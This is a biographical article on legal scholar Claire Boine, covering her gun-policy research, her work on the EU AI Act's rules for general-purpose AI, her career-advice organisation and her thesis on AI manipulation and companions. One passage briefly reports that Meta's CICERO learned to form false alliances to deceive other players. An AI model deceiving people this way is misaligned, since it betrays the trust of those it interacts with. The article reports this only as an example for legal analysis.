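# Claire Boine: career and work in AI law and policy

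## From human rights and gun policy to AI, 2010–2020

Claire Boine is a French-trained legal scholar who works on artificial intelligence (AI) law and policy. She is an assistant professor at the European University Institute, a postgraduate university in Florence, and the founder of Successif, an organisation that helps people move into careers dealing with AI risk. She received her doctorate from the University of Ottawa in 2025 for research on EU law on AI, and in 2021–2022 she was a senior research fellow at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. She began in asylum law and human rights, then spent several years researching American gun policy.

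Much of her legal work concerns the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The Act bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk and leaves most others largely unregulated. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of its other rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

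General-purpose AI means a model or system that can do many different tasks and was not built for just one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples.

AI companions are chatbots that companies sell as friends, partners, mentors or similar, and with which users form lasting relationships. In her doctoral thesis, *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, Boine (2025) uses them as a case study of the harms that gaps in EU law can lead to, from emotional distress to severe psychological manipulation.

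### Degrees and human rights work

Boine earned a first degree in history at Paris IV Sorbonne in 2010, according to her profile at The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics. She then studied political science at the University of Toulouse (2014), where she also earned a graduate diploma in conflict analysis. Her law degree from Nantes and Master in Public Policy from Harvard are both dated 2017.

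Her profiles describe the Nantes degree in different ways. At the OECD it is a "JD", the professional degree that American lawyers take after a first degree. The University of Ottawa's *Claire Boine*, an archived staff page, has only "a law degree", while The Conversation gives "Master II Droit". The Rockefeller Institute's *Claire Boine*, from a public policy research centre in New York State, combines the two as "JD (Master 2)" and adds the specialism, European and international law. The French qualification is the master 2, the second and final year of a master's degree, which students normally reach after five years at university. France awards no JD, so the label is a loose translation for American readers. (The same goes for Toulouse: the "master" or "MA" of the English-language profiles is a master 1, the first year of the two.)

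Boine moved to the United States in 2014, expecting to spend one year at Harvard. In 2015 she joined the Asylum Law Clinic at Harvard Law School, where students work on asylum seekers' cases, and the University of Ottawa records that she received honours for it. The Carr Center for Human Rights, part of the Harvard Kennedy School, then selected her as a Human Rights Emerging Leader for 2016–2017. Her other subjects in these years included human trafficking and the use of torture. After the master's degree she stayed at Harvard as a researcher. The Conversation describes this as a one-year post, but Boine says in her thesis that it lasted seven months, which fits better with a job that began and ended in 2017.

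### Which gun laws go with fewer homicides?

In December 2017, a former human resources professional who was helping Boine look for work passed her CV to Michael Siegel, a professor of community health sciences at Boston University. Siegel had spent much of his career fighting the tobacco industry, and as an undergraduate had got a bill on second-hand smoke in restaurants through the Rhode Island legislature. He hired her as a research scholar from 2018, on a grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health philanthropy. Boine credits him with showing her that academic work could change policy.

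Siegel and Boine's best-documented study, *What Are the Most Effective Policies in Reducing Gun Homicides?* (2019), was meant to help state legislators choose between competing gun bills. Most earlier research was little help with this because it had tested only one or two kinds of law at a time. Siegel and Boine used a database of state firearm laws from 1991 to 2016 and put eight types of law into a single statistical model.

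Siegel and Boine (2019) explain the method, a difference-in-differences analysis, in *What are the most effective policies in reducing firearm violence?*, a set of slides on the same research. The analysis compares the change in a state's homicide rate after it passes a law with the change over the same years in states that did not pass one. The model also accounts for fixed differences between states and for nationwide changes in a given year. They also controlled for poverty, unemployment, income inequality, police numbers, other crime, alcohol consumption, the density of gun dealers and an indirect measure of gun ownership.

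The table shows how much higher or lower the total homicide rate was where each law was in force, other things being equal.

| Type of state law | States with the law in 2016 | Difference in total homicide rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun ban for people with violent misdemeanours | 4 | −19.3% | −25.6% to −12.4% |
| "May issue" permits (police may refuse a concealed carry permit) | 9 | −11.1% | −15.9% to −5.4% |
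| Universal background checks | 12 | −9.6% | −18.2% to −0.1% |
| Ban on gun trafficking | 13 | −3.8% | −11.4% to +4.5% |
| No "stand your ground" law | 26 | −2.3% | −7.2% to +2.9% |
| One handgun per month | 3 | −0.7% | −9.2% to +8.6% |
| Assault weapons ban | 5 | +3.2% | −11.1% to +19.9% |
| Ban on large capacity magazines | 7 | +3.7% | −5.0% to +13.3% |

Only the top three intervals exclude zero, and the one for universal background checks barely does. The largest estimate, for violent misdemeanours (lesser offences such as simple assault), is based on a law that only four states had in 2016. Compared with states that had none of the three laws, homicide rates were 10.1% lower in states with one, 22.3% lower in states with two, and 34.6% lower in states with all three.

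The result is more persuasive because homicides without guns fell little under these laws. If the states had been becoming safer for other reasons, those homicides should have fallen too. Under violent misdemeanour laws, the firearm homicide rate was 26.7% lower, while the rate of other homicides was 4.3% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under may-issue laws, the firearm homicide rate was 15.0% lower and the rate of other homicides was unchanged.

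Siegel and Boine concluded that laws on who may have a gun matter more for overall homicide than laws on what kind of gun people may buy. They attribute this partly to legal definitions of assault weapons, which often depend on features unrelated to how deadly the weapon is. In Massachusetts, they point out, an owner could exempt a rifle with a folding stock from the ban by driving a nail through the stock.

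Siegel and Boine cautioned that low homicide rates may make states more likely to pass gun laws, rather than the laws reducing homicide. They also cautioned against dismissing the five laws without a significant result, because a narrow law may help a small group without changing a state's total, and because the model largely ignored enforcement. The slides include stronger claims, that laws on types of weapon "have no effect on overall homicide" and that mental health is not a predictor of violence. The second claim is based on the lack of a significant result for bans tied to mental illness or substance abuse. The data do not support claims this strong. Other researchers had also reached conflicting results. Siegel and Boine list a 2018 study of urban counties by Crifasi and colleagues in which background check laws and violent misdemeanour laws were associated with higher firearm homicide,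 by 16% and 14% respectively.

Boine writes in the thesis that states adopted many of her recommendations, but she doesn't name the states or the laws, so the claim rests on her word. The slides are on the website of Virginia's State Crime Commission, which suggests that the work reached people who advise lawmakers in at least one state. In 2022 the US Supreme Court struck down New York's version of one of the three favoured policies, the may-issue rule, in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. New York had required applicants to show a special need to carry a gun.

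### Gun culture and shared values

In the homicide study, Siegel and Boine also made the political argument that targeting dangerous people would avoid alienating gun owners who felt blamed for violence. They cited polling in which 97% of people in gun-owning households supported universal background checks but only 53% supported a ban on assault weapons. Much of Boine's remaining work in Boston followed from this argument and examined who gun owners are, what they value and why those who favour regulation so rarely say so.

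In 2020 Boine led a paper that identified three gun cultures in the United States, whereas many researchers had treated gun culture as one thing, often as a trait of the South. She and four colleagues gathered state-level figures for 1998 to 2016, such as hunting licences, handgun purchases and subscriptions to the magazines of the National Rifle Association, the main gun lobby. They then used a statistical technique to group variables that tended to move together. The three cultures centred on recreation, self-defence and activism around the Second Amendment, the constitutional right to bear arms. Boston University's *Gun Culture 3.0* (2020) reports that the activist culture was most common in liberal, urban states with stronger gun laws, while the recreational culture was declining and the self-defence culture was growing.

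In her thesis, Boine calls her definition of gun culture the leading one in the field. That is hard to test, and at least one specialist has resisted part of it. David Yamane is the sociologist behind the term "Gun Culture 2.0" for the shift towards self-defence. In *The Meaning of Guns to Gun Owners in the US* (2020), a post on his blog of the same name, he recalls that Siegel and Boine told him after a conference session that his work had informed theirs. But he did not accept the idea of a third gun culture, which a post linked from the blog's *Gun Culture 3.0?* (2021) describes as premature.

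Siegel and Boine directed the shared values project, the larger of the two, which received $599,413 over 36 months from Evidence for Action, a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation programme. According to the programme's *Identifying Shared Values to Support an Inclusive Culture of Health Around Firearms*, the researchers sought to find out which subcultures exist among gun owners, what values they have in common, and whether particular messages could change their opinions or involve them in preventing gun violence.

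The team began with a national survey of 2,086 gun owners in 2019. Nine in ten did not see owning a gun as an important part of their identity, and 59% kept one mainly for defence. According to Evidence for Action's *The Meaning of Guns to Gun Owners in the U.S*, about 70% were reluctant to voice support for prevention policies because they felt alienated. Siegel thought public health researchers had caused some of this alienation by failing to respect people's decision to own a gun.

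*The effectiveness of value-based messages to engage gun owners on firearm policies* (Boine, Siegel and Maiga, 2022) tested that reading in a follow-up with the same people a year later. Of these, 1,550 responded, and the study tested thirteen messages in three consecutive experiments. One experiment randomly assigned five stories about keeping guns from domestic abusers, each built around values such as freedom, care or loyalty. Another matched messages to six types of owner, from hunters to people who had simply inherited a gun. In the last, three quarters of the sample read a script that respected their choice to own a gun and offered a balanced set of policies, and the rest read plain statistics on gun violence.

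The respectful script did best, raising owners' willingness to take part in eight kinds of advocacy, such as contacting an official or talking to other owners. The story about loyalty increased support for taking guns from people under domestic violence orders. Both results reflect what people said immediately after reading a text, not whether they later acted on it, and the people who stayed for the second survey were more often white and male than the original sample. By this point Boine had spent several years measuring how a message can act on someone's values, a subject close to the question of manipulation that she later took up as a lawyer.

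### How AI came in

Boine first pursued AI outside work. She describes how her interest began in the acknowledgements of her thesis, written years later. In the week she arrived in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2014, she befriended a group of physics doctoral students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One friend from those years taught her some quantum physics, and another taught her linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices on which machine learning relies. A third, the mathematician David Rolnick, got her interested in AI, and she writes that she owes him her "current trajectory". Rolnick, now a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, later wrote a paper on general-purpose AI with her.

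In 2019, while still working on gun policy, she took a course in deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. She later took an introductory course on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. In 2020 she got access to the OpenAI playground, a web page for trying out the company's models, and tested GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year. Few legal scholars had used such a system then, two years before ChatGPT. She also designed an experiment in a language she had invented, to see how much GPT-3 could infer, and a friend automated it.

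Boine started a doctorate partly for practical reasons. She had, in her words, "accidentally become an academic". In Boston she found that she loved research and teaching, and concluded that she could not stay in the profession without a PhD. She chose AI as her subject because it already filled her free time. She approached Céline Castets-Renard, one of the founders of digital law in France and by then a professor at the University of Ottawa, and became her first doctoral candidate there.

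Boine changed fields gradually. Her first listed publication on AI, *In Love with a Corporation Without Knowing It*, appeared in 2020, the same year as the gun culture paper. She held the Boston post until 2021. The experiments on messages came out in 2022, and a book chapter on Black women and armed citizenship followed in 2023, when she was already well into her legal work on AI.

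## The Future of Life Institute and general-purpose AI, 2020–2023

According to the University of Ottawa, Boine first worked there on technologies that disproportionately affect women and on how AI law and fundamental rights apply to them. She also directed the Women and AI project at the university's research chair on accountable AI, was an associate researcher at the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, and served in an OECD expert group on AI policy. Her profiles give no exact dates for these roles, but the research chair still listed her as leader of Women and AI in June 2022.

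According to her OECD profile, Boine's 2021–2022 fellowship at the Future of Life Institute dealt with existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. She was to produce policy recommendations on AI and biotechnology for the United States, the EU and Canada, and to develop and test a method of policy analysis for long-term problems. The AI Act was therefore one part of her job, and the part best documented publicly, since her list of publications at The Conversation includes nothing on biotechnology or the new method.

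Boine writes in her thesis that during her doctorate she worked at a think tank that did a good deal of advocacy with the European Commission on the Act. She doesn't name it, but the institute fits the description. The Canadian government also consulted her on AI legislation. She was studying a law she was trying to change, and she gives this as her reason for disclosing her position and beliefs in the thesis.

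### A term for systems without a purpose

The first draft of the Act sorted AI systems largely by intended purpose, meaning the use a maker states for its product. In a leaked version from April 2021, Boine found no provision for systems like GPT-3, which she had tried and thought capable of harm. She pointed out the gap in February 2022 in a short article for the French law journal *Dalloz IP/IT*, "L'IA générale et la proposition de règlement de la Commission européenne", hoping the Commission would revise the text.

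Boine used "general purpose AI system" to mean a system with no intended purpose in the AI Act's sense. Some computer scientists had used the term for a machine with human-level ability at most tasks, and she recalls that engineers and policymakers misunderstood each other as a result. She believes she may have been the first to use it in the legal sense, but the published evidence is against this. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) quotes a November 2021 amendment by the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. The amendment contains the same term and provides that such systems have no intended purpose under the Act. Boine could still have been first if she used the term earlier in unpublished work.

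Boine also helped define general-purpose AI. The EU's draft definition relied on a list of functions such as translation and speech recognition, so it could cover a program that only transcribes speech. *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, published on the OECD's site, called for a clearer line between these systems and others. With Richard Mallah, Boine drafted an alternative, which Gutierrez and colleagues published in 2023. It covers any system that can do, or can learn to do, "a range of distinct tasks", which may include some it was not specifically trained for. EU lawmakers chose different wording for the adopted Act, which defines a general-purpose system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes.

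### The institute's proposals of May 2022

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) is a short set of draft articles for the Council and the European Parliament. It lists a contact but no authors, so Boine's part in it, if any, is unknown.

The institute wanted the original makers of general-purpose systems to carry most of the duties. They would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks and register their systems in an EU database. An independent body would have to assess each system before it went on sale. A company that adapted a system for a high-risk use would become a provider alongside the original maker.

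The institute argued that the Act should cover the makers of general-purpose models because they were better able than their customers to make the models comply. If the Act left makers out, that work would fall to European companies, many of them small, which had bought the models from large American firms and could not fully inspect them. The institute also argued that a single flaw in a model could spread to every product built on it, and gave the example of GPT-3, in which researchers had found a bias against Muslims.

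That month, the Council moved in this direction under its French presidency. Its new text placed most of the high-risk duties on makers, but exempted any maker that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected makers to simply add that exclusion to their terms of use. By November 2022, the Council had decided to leave the details to a later implementing act. OpenAI released ChatGPT days later, while the Parliament was still working on its version.

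### Why intended purpose fails for general-purpose AI

Boine and Rolnick presented their paper at We Robot 2023, a conference on the law and policy of robotics and AI, while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. According to Boine's thesis, Rolnick wrote the definitions of two technical terms, worked with her on a third, pointed out one policy problem and checked the technical claims. He estimated his share of the work at under 5%.

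Boine and Rolnick begin with how EU officials' view of AI changed. In 2018 the Commission defined AI as systems that show intelligent behaviour and act with some autonomy. The 2021 proposal defined it as "software" that produces outputs for objectives set by humans. Boine and Rolnick attribute this change to two scandals involving fairly simple statistics. In one, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a program American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. In the other, Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target voters.

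The evidence for this account is suggestive. Bias in predicting reoffending is one of the few concrete harms in the Commission's white paper of February 2020, which set out the approach of the later Act. But several influences could have led to the same definition, and Boine and Rolnick cite no officials who said these cases shaped it.

They find three assumptions about harm in the draft:

- **Context:** a system is dangerous if someone uses it in a sensitive area such as policing, schooling or hiring. By their count, 18 of the 21 high-risk uses in the original list involved helping to decide whether a person gets a service or can exercise a right.
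- **Individuals:** harm falls on particular people, such as a rejected job applicant, and not on society as a whole.
- **Data:** harm comes from faulty or biased datasets, so good data management will largely prevent it.

The draft linked these assumptions through intended purpose, a concept from EU product safety law. Boine and Rolnick illustrate it with geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain soil. A manufacturer follows one technical standard if the fabric is for a road and another if it is for a dam. In consumer law, a French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres over the height limit for the competitions the buyer wanted it for. Under the draft Act, an AI system's purpose likewise helped to determine whether it was high-risk, how its maker had to test it, how accurate it had to be and how long its logs had to be kept.

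This works for a program that sorts CVs, but GPT-3 had no comparable purpose. It came out in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal. People could use such a model to answer emails, draft contracts or write code. Researchers got a language model to reproduce COMPAS scores. Developers regularly discover abilities in their models that they had not planned.

Boine and Rolnick concluded that neither the maker of a general-purpose model nor its customer could comply with the draft. It required the maker to reduce risks during design and to use data suited to the people on whom the system would be used, but the maker doesn't know who those people are. A public body that later used the model in a school or court would know, but to comply it would need access to the training data, the technical documentation and probably the means to retrain the model. Boine and Rolnick expected such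 bodies either to ignore the rules or to avoid the models, because few could afford to comply.

They go too far in saying that makers cannot comply. Accuracy depends on the task, but a maker can protect a model against theft or keep records of its training without knowing every use. The institute's proposals already allowed for this difference by requiring full compliance with some duties and best efforts on the rest.

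### Harms and remedies

To show that the three assumptions fail, Boine and Rolnick list eight possible harms from general-purpose systems, including bias, libel, deepfakes and malware. They judge that strict data rules might prevent only the first, and probably not even that. Some of their cases fit the argument well. Lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, although nobody had used the system to decide a case. ChatGPT also falsely accused an American radio host, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. (Walters sued, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025.)

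Boine and Rolnick's other examples are weaker. They cite researchers who got a drug-discovery model to propose 40,000 toxic molecules by setting it to select for toxicity instead of against it. This shows that a model with sound data can cause harm, but the model was specialised. Their example for weapons of mass destruction is ChaosGPT, a program set up to destroy humanity, but by their account it only compiled research on such weapons.

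By June 2023 the Parliament had added duties for makers of "foundation models", models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Boine and Rolnick considered this a great improvement but saw two problems. The Parliament required an appropriate level of predictability, which nobody knew how to achieve. It also relied on makers' own assessments of risk. A company that reported high risks would reach the market later than a rival that played them down, so the rule could favour the riskier product.

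Boine and Rolnick's own proposals were mostly about information. They wanted makers to disclose "hand patches", fixes that block one way of getting round a model's safeguards but leave the underlying weakness in place, a problem Rolnick had raised. Disclosure would show regulators how many such fixes a model needs, but the 2023 paper does not address the obvious objection that a public list could also help attackers. They also wanted broader incident reporting, a public database like those in aviation, and a way for employees to report dangerous systems directly to the authorities.

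Margot Kaminski, a law professor who commented on the paper at the conference, raised a different objection. Boine recalls Kaminski saying that Boine seemed to treat the development of AI as inevitable. Boine accepted the point, and it led her to the social study of science and technology, which became part of her thesis method.

### What the adopted Act changed

The EU kept the use-based rules and added separate ones for general-purpose models. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, calls this a parallel regime and attributes it to the arrival of models such as ChatGPT during the negotiations. All makers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, although most open-source models are exempt from this requirement.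 Models trained with more than a certain amount of computation are presumed under the Act to have "systemic risk". Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

This solves part of the problem that Boine and Rolnick described, because a maker's duties no longer depend on knowing the final use. The Act omits most of their proposals, as the table shows.

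| Proposal in the 2023 paper | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Makers publish their hand patches | No such duty |
| Victims can report harm and start an investigation | Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach, but the authority need not investigate |
| Reportable incidents include criminal use and harm to society | Covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights |
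| The incident database is public | Reports go to the authorities |
| Employees can report risky systems to the EU's AI Office | EU whistleblower protection extends to breaches of the Act, and the AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025 |

Boine updated the paper repeatedly as the law changed, and the final version appeared in the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology* in early 2025. In the thesis version, she argues that many products are still covered by neither set of rules. A writing assistant is usually not a high-risk use, and its model may be too small to count as a systemic risk. Yet a teacher who starts grading pupils with a chatbot could become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties that no teacher could fulfil. Boine proposes regulating whole systems instead of models, and requiring risk assessments, adversarial testing and disclosure for general-purpose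 systems of any size.

Others accept the diagnosis but do not consider the Act a failure. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* acknowledges that the original framework had a gap. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) argue in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the law's success depends on enforcement, cooperation within and beyond Europe, and the EU's ability to adapt. Boine's objection is more basic, since better enforcement would not help with a product that the substantive rules do not cover.

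### Civil liability

Boine's chapter "Artificial Intelligence and civil liability in the European Union" covers liability law, which decides who pays after harm occurs, whereas the AI Act is meant to prevent harm. It appeared in a 2023 volume on comparative AI law that Castets-Renard co-edited. At the time, the EU was considering an AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in September 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the damage.

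The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It does not provide compensation for discrimination or invasion of privacy as such, so victims of those harms still depend mainly on national law and other EU rules such as data protection.

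### Successif

Successif began in May 2022 as EA Pathfinder, named after effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Much of the movement's career advice was for students and recent graduates. Successif set out to help people with at least five years' work experience move into jobs on global problems, including AI safety, pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change, animal welfare and global health. It offered mentoring, workshops, peer groups and introductions to employers. It also ran leadership workshops for women, who in its experience often applied for jobs below their level.

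About a year in, Boine, writing as ClaireB, reported on the movement's online forum that Successif had advised 102 people, 43 of them women. When they applied, 44 were interested in global health and development and 38 in AI safety, and they could choose more than one field. The team had interviewed 24 of them in depth. She said Successif selected people for competence, motivation and commitment to effective causes and the prevention of existential risks, and generally did not count PhD years as work experience.

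In late 2023 Successif turned mainly to AI, although more of its early clients had been interested in global health than in AI. It argued that dangerous AI might arrive soon and that experienced people could start work without years of study. From then on it reserved individual advice mostly for people seeking AI jobs. It also announced free courses in media work, policy advocacy, policy analysis and governance research. Successif published only part of its research on the AI job market because it didn't want to help people with no interest in reducing risk get the same jobs.

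Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* reports that by 2025 the organisation had held more than 400 advising sessions with over 200 professionals. It also reports that a school principal received an offer to become a research manager at an AI governance think tank, and that a digital designer became a project director at an AI alignment organisation. These figures measure activity more than effect, because Successif does not give the share of clients who changed jobs or estimate how many would have done so without its help. A reader of its first post had raised this problem, noting from experience with management training that people often feel they have improved a lot without doing measurably better at work. Boine later stepped down from the organisation's leadership.

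## The doctorate on manipulation and AI companions, 2020–2025

Boine was writing her doctorate in Ottawa while she worked on the AI Act and built Successif. An early profile described the dissertation as a study of gender, technology and law. The finished thesis is mainly about EU law on AI, although Boine draws on feminist legal scholars and discusses how male users treat female chatbots.

Boine wrote about attachment to machines from the start. *In Love with a Corporation Without Knowing It* (2020), written with Castets-Renard and the Toulouse roboticists Aurélie Clodic and Rachid Alami, discusses the unequal relationship between the users and makers of social robots. Its main point, which Boine repeats in her thesis, is that people who treat a machine like a person may forget the company behind it, which has more power than they do and can draw conclusions about them. She developed the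 idea in a February 2023 case study for MIT on emotional attachment to AI companions and European law. An updated version became the last of the three case studies in her thesis.

### Mentors and committee

Early in the doctorate, Boine interviewed roboticists and computer scientists about how they understood AI and whether they thought it needed a body. One of them was Raja Chatila, a roboticist at Sorbonne University who later joined her committee.

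In 2021 she interviewed Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, about data loyalty, which she was trying to apply to AI. Hartzog and Neil Richards, of Washington University in St. Louis, argue that companies should owe a duty of loyalty to the people whose data they hold. They borrow the idea from fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interest of someone who depends on you, as a lawyer must for a client. The idea fits companion apps well because users confide in them without being able to check what their makers do with the information.

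Hartzog invited Boine to the 2022 Privacy Law Scholars Conference, her first conference on digital law. At one point she doubted that anyone would hire her to teach AI law, given her mix of disciplines and legal systems. Hartzog and Richards read her work and encouraged her, and she writes that she might otherwise have given up. Richards then created a post for her, which Washington University lists as a research fellowship at its Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law. She had needed to work throughout the doctorate to support herself, and the fellowship let her concentrate on her own research. Richards also taught her American privacy and fiduciary law, and how to write for American law reviews. Two American law reviews published her main articles in 2025.

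Hartzog and Chatila sat on the thesis committee with Ryan Calo of the University of Washington, whose writing on law and the social study of technology was Boine's starting point. The external member was Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius of Radboud University in the Netherlands. Boine relied on work by several of her examiners but did not always agree with it. Zuiderveen Borgesius and his co-authors had suggested that targeted political advertising might draw uninterested citizens into politics. Boine thought this too optimistic, because people with no firm opinion are the easiest to sway by how an issue is framed. Her evidence includes a television comedy segment in which passers-by rejected "Obamacare" but supported the Affordable Care Act, which is the same law. The segment illustrates her point but is weak evidence for it, since the producers chose which answers to show.

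### Hidden assumptions

Boine defines an assumption as a belief that would have to be true for a law to make sense. For example, asking people to consent to terms of service makes sense only if they read them. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy an ordinary internet user encounters in a year would take 76 working days. She argues that EU law cannot prevent or remedy certain harms from AI because it rests on assumptions like this one, which lawmakers neither state nor question. She looked for these assumptions in drafts, recitals and Commission documents, and developed the argument through general-purpose AI, manipulation and AI companions.

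Her most vivid example is how the EU set the AI Act's computation threshold for systemic risk. Non-profits worried about existential risk had proposed using computation as a measure of capability, and so of danger. According to Boine, a parliamentary staffer looked up online how much computation the leading models had used and arrived at 10²⁴ operations. Companies lobbied for 10²⁶. On the last night of negotiations, in December 2023, the exhausted parties settled on 10²⁵. Canadian officials later asked Boine to compile the scientific evidence behind the EU's figure. She left the episode out of her three case studies because she knew of it through her own contacts and other researchers could not reproduce the finding.

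Boine says she picked the assumptions she thought most likely to leave gaps in the law, so her cases can show that an unexamined belief may weaken a law, but not how often this happens. It is also hard to tell how much of a law comes from belief and how much from bargaining. Lobbying and fatigue shaped the figure of 10²⁵ at least as much as any theory of risk did.

### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 of the AI Act contains two bans on manipulation. The general one applies only if an AI system meets several conditions at once:

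- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- It distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The other ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. It too requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

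Boine (2025) argues in *The AI Act Manipulation Gap* that these bans cover too little. The leaked draft of April 2021 went further and would have banned systems that use "choice architectures", the way an interface arranges people's options, to steer them into decisions against their interests. The proposal the Commission published a week later referred instead to "subliminal techniques". The Commission's example was an inaudible sound in a lorry driver's cab that pushes the driver to stay on the road longer than is safe.

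Boine attributes the narrower text to two old ideas. One is that healthy adults decide rationally as long as they have the facts and can refuse. A Commission staff document said that existing rules on transparency, consent and unfair practices were already "guaranteeing the free will and choice of people". The other is that manipulation has to be imperceptible. She disputes the first idea by citing decades of research on bias and on how people invent reasons for decisions they have already made. She also points out that subliminal advertising works only in narrow conditions, such as when someone is already thirsty and choosing between two drinks. She knew this from her years in public health, and it first made her suspicious of the draft.

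The evidence that these beliefs shaped the law is mixed. The staff document supports her reading. But the leaked draft shows that officials considered open manipulation before removing it, and the staff document gives a practical reason for the removal, which is that other laws already dealt with it. Boine herself thinks the Commission probably wanted to keep nudging legal, meaning small changes in how options appear, such as putting water at eye level in a canteen. The translations don't point to a single theory of the mind either. The French proposal referred to techniques that act on the unconscious, and the German one to techniques that people do not consciously perceive.

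### Manipulation in plain sight

Most of the practices that worry Boine are visible. For example, a shop's website shows a fake countdown to the end of a sale, or a chatbot appears to share a secret so that the user will share one back, which Calo calls "disclosure ratcheting". But Boine distinguishes four things people may not know in such cases: whose goals a system serves, that it is trying to influence them, which technique it is using, and what the company knows about them.

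Intention is a further difficulty. Meta tried to train CICERO, a system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, to deal honestly with other players, but it learned to form false alliances so that opponents would leave themselves open to attack. No one at Meta had asked for this, so a law that depends on the manipulator's intention would be hard to apply.

Boine also describes two effects on politics. People tend to believe claims they hear from many sides, and a firm that follows one voter across several websites can create that impression for that voter alone. She calls this a simulated availability cascade. The "Babel technique" is her term for sending different groups messages that appeal to conflicting values, while keeping each group from seeing the others' messages. Her main example of both is Cambridge Analytica, which worked for the Trump campaign and the National Rifle Association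 at the same time. In its documents, the company credited one advertisement with raising Hillary Clinton's unfavourable ratings by nearly 16 points in some groups, but it was describing its own success, so the figure is weak evidence that the methods worked. Since October 2025, an EU regulation on political advertising has restricted such targeting, including the use of apparently harmless data as a stand-in for religion or political opinion.

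### "Using someone as a means against themselves"

Boine proposes to define manipulation as "using someone as a means against themselves". The idea of using someone as a means comes from Kant, who held that people must never be treated merely as means. A company that uses AI to advertise beauty products to women when they feel most insecure is using them for profit, but a campaign that reaches the same women at the same moment to improve their body image is not, because its goal is their well-being. "Against themselves" means that the result goes against the person's interests, or that someone has used the person's own traits or biases against them without their knowledge.

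She then proposes a rule based on this idea. It would ban AI systems that rely on techniques or information unknown to a person, if these are likely to produce a decision that the person would not otherwise have made and that serves one of the system's operators. She replaces the requirement of harm with this requirement that the decision serve an operator, partly because manipulation already violates human dignity and partly because the harm is often impossible to measure. Her approach is close to that of Hartzog and Richards, who with Johanna Gunawan and others describe manipulative design as a kind of disloyalty, in which a company serves itself at the user's expense.

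However, the rule does not match the definition well. It does not require the decision to be against the person's interests, so a bookshop whose algorithm leads a reader to a novel she loves, by means she knows nothing about, would seem to break it. The rule also misses manipulation that people recognise but can't resist. Boine cites research in which manipulative web designs still influenced users who knew about them, and many people in love with a chatbot know that it is a machine.

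### A needless ban, or a broader one than it looks?

Grady made the opposite complaint in October 2022 in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. He and Boine both trace the fear of hidden messages to the Cold War and find little evidence that such messages work. Grady wrote that the best-known experiment, in which a cinema supposedly sold 57% more popcorn by flashing an advert during a film, was a hoax. But he opposed any ban, whereas Boine wants a wider one. He argued that other laws already covered real manipulation and that a ban would deter useful products, such as a wearable that reduces hunger through vibrations too faint to feel. He wanted undisclosed subliminal techniques classed as high-risk instead.

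His argument is strongest against the proposal's wording and weakest on the other laws. Of these, he relies most on the Digital Services Act, which bans manipulative design only on online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. That ban generally doesn't cover private conversations with a chatbot.

Both responded to a text that later changed. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban on subliminal ones and extended it to systems that distort behaviour unintentionally. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines describe manipulative techniques as ones that exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. The ban applies even if the person notices the technique but cannot resist it, and even if the company intended no harm,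 unless the effect was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions.

The guidelines come close to the broad reading of "purposefully" that Boine had urged, under which a company is responsible for what its system learns to do. They go further than her own rule in how they treat manipulation that people notice. Her objection to the harm requirement still applies. The Future of Privacy Forum also concludes that the threshold is high and partly subjective, because a regulator must show significant harm and a plausible causal link between the technique and that harm.

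### Replika

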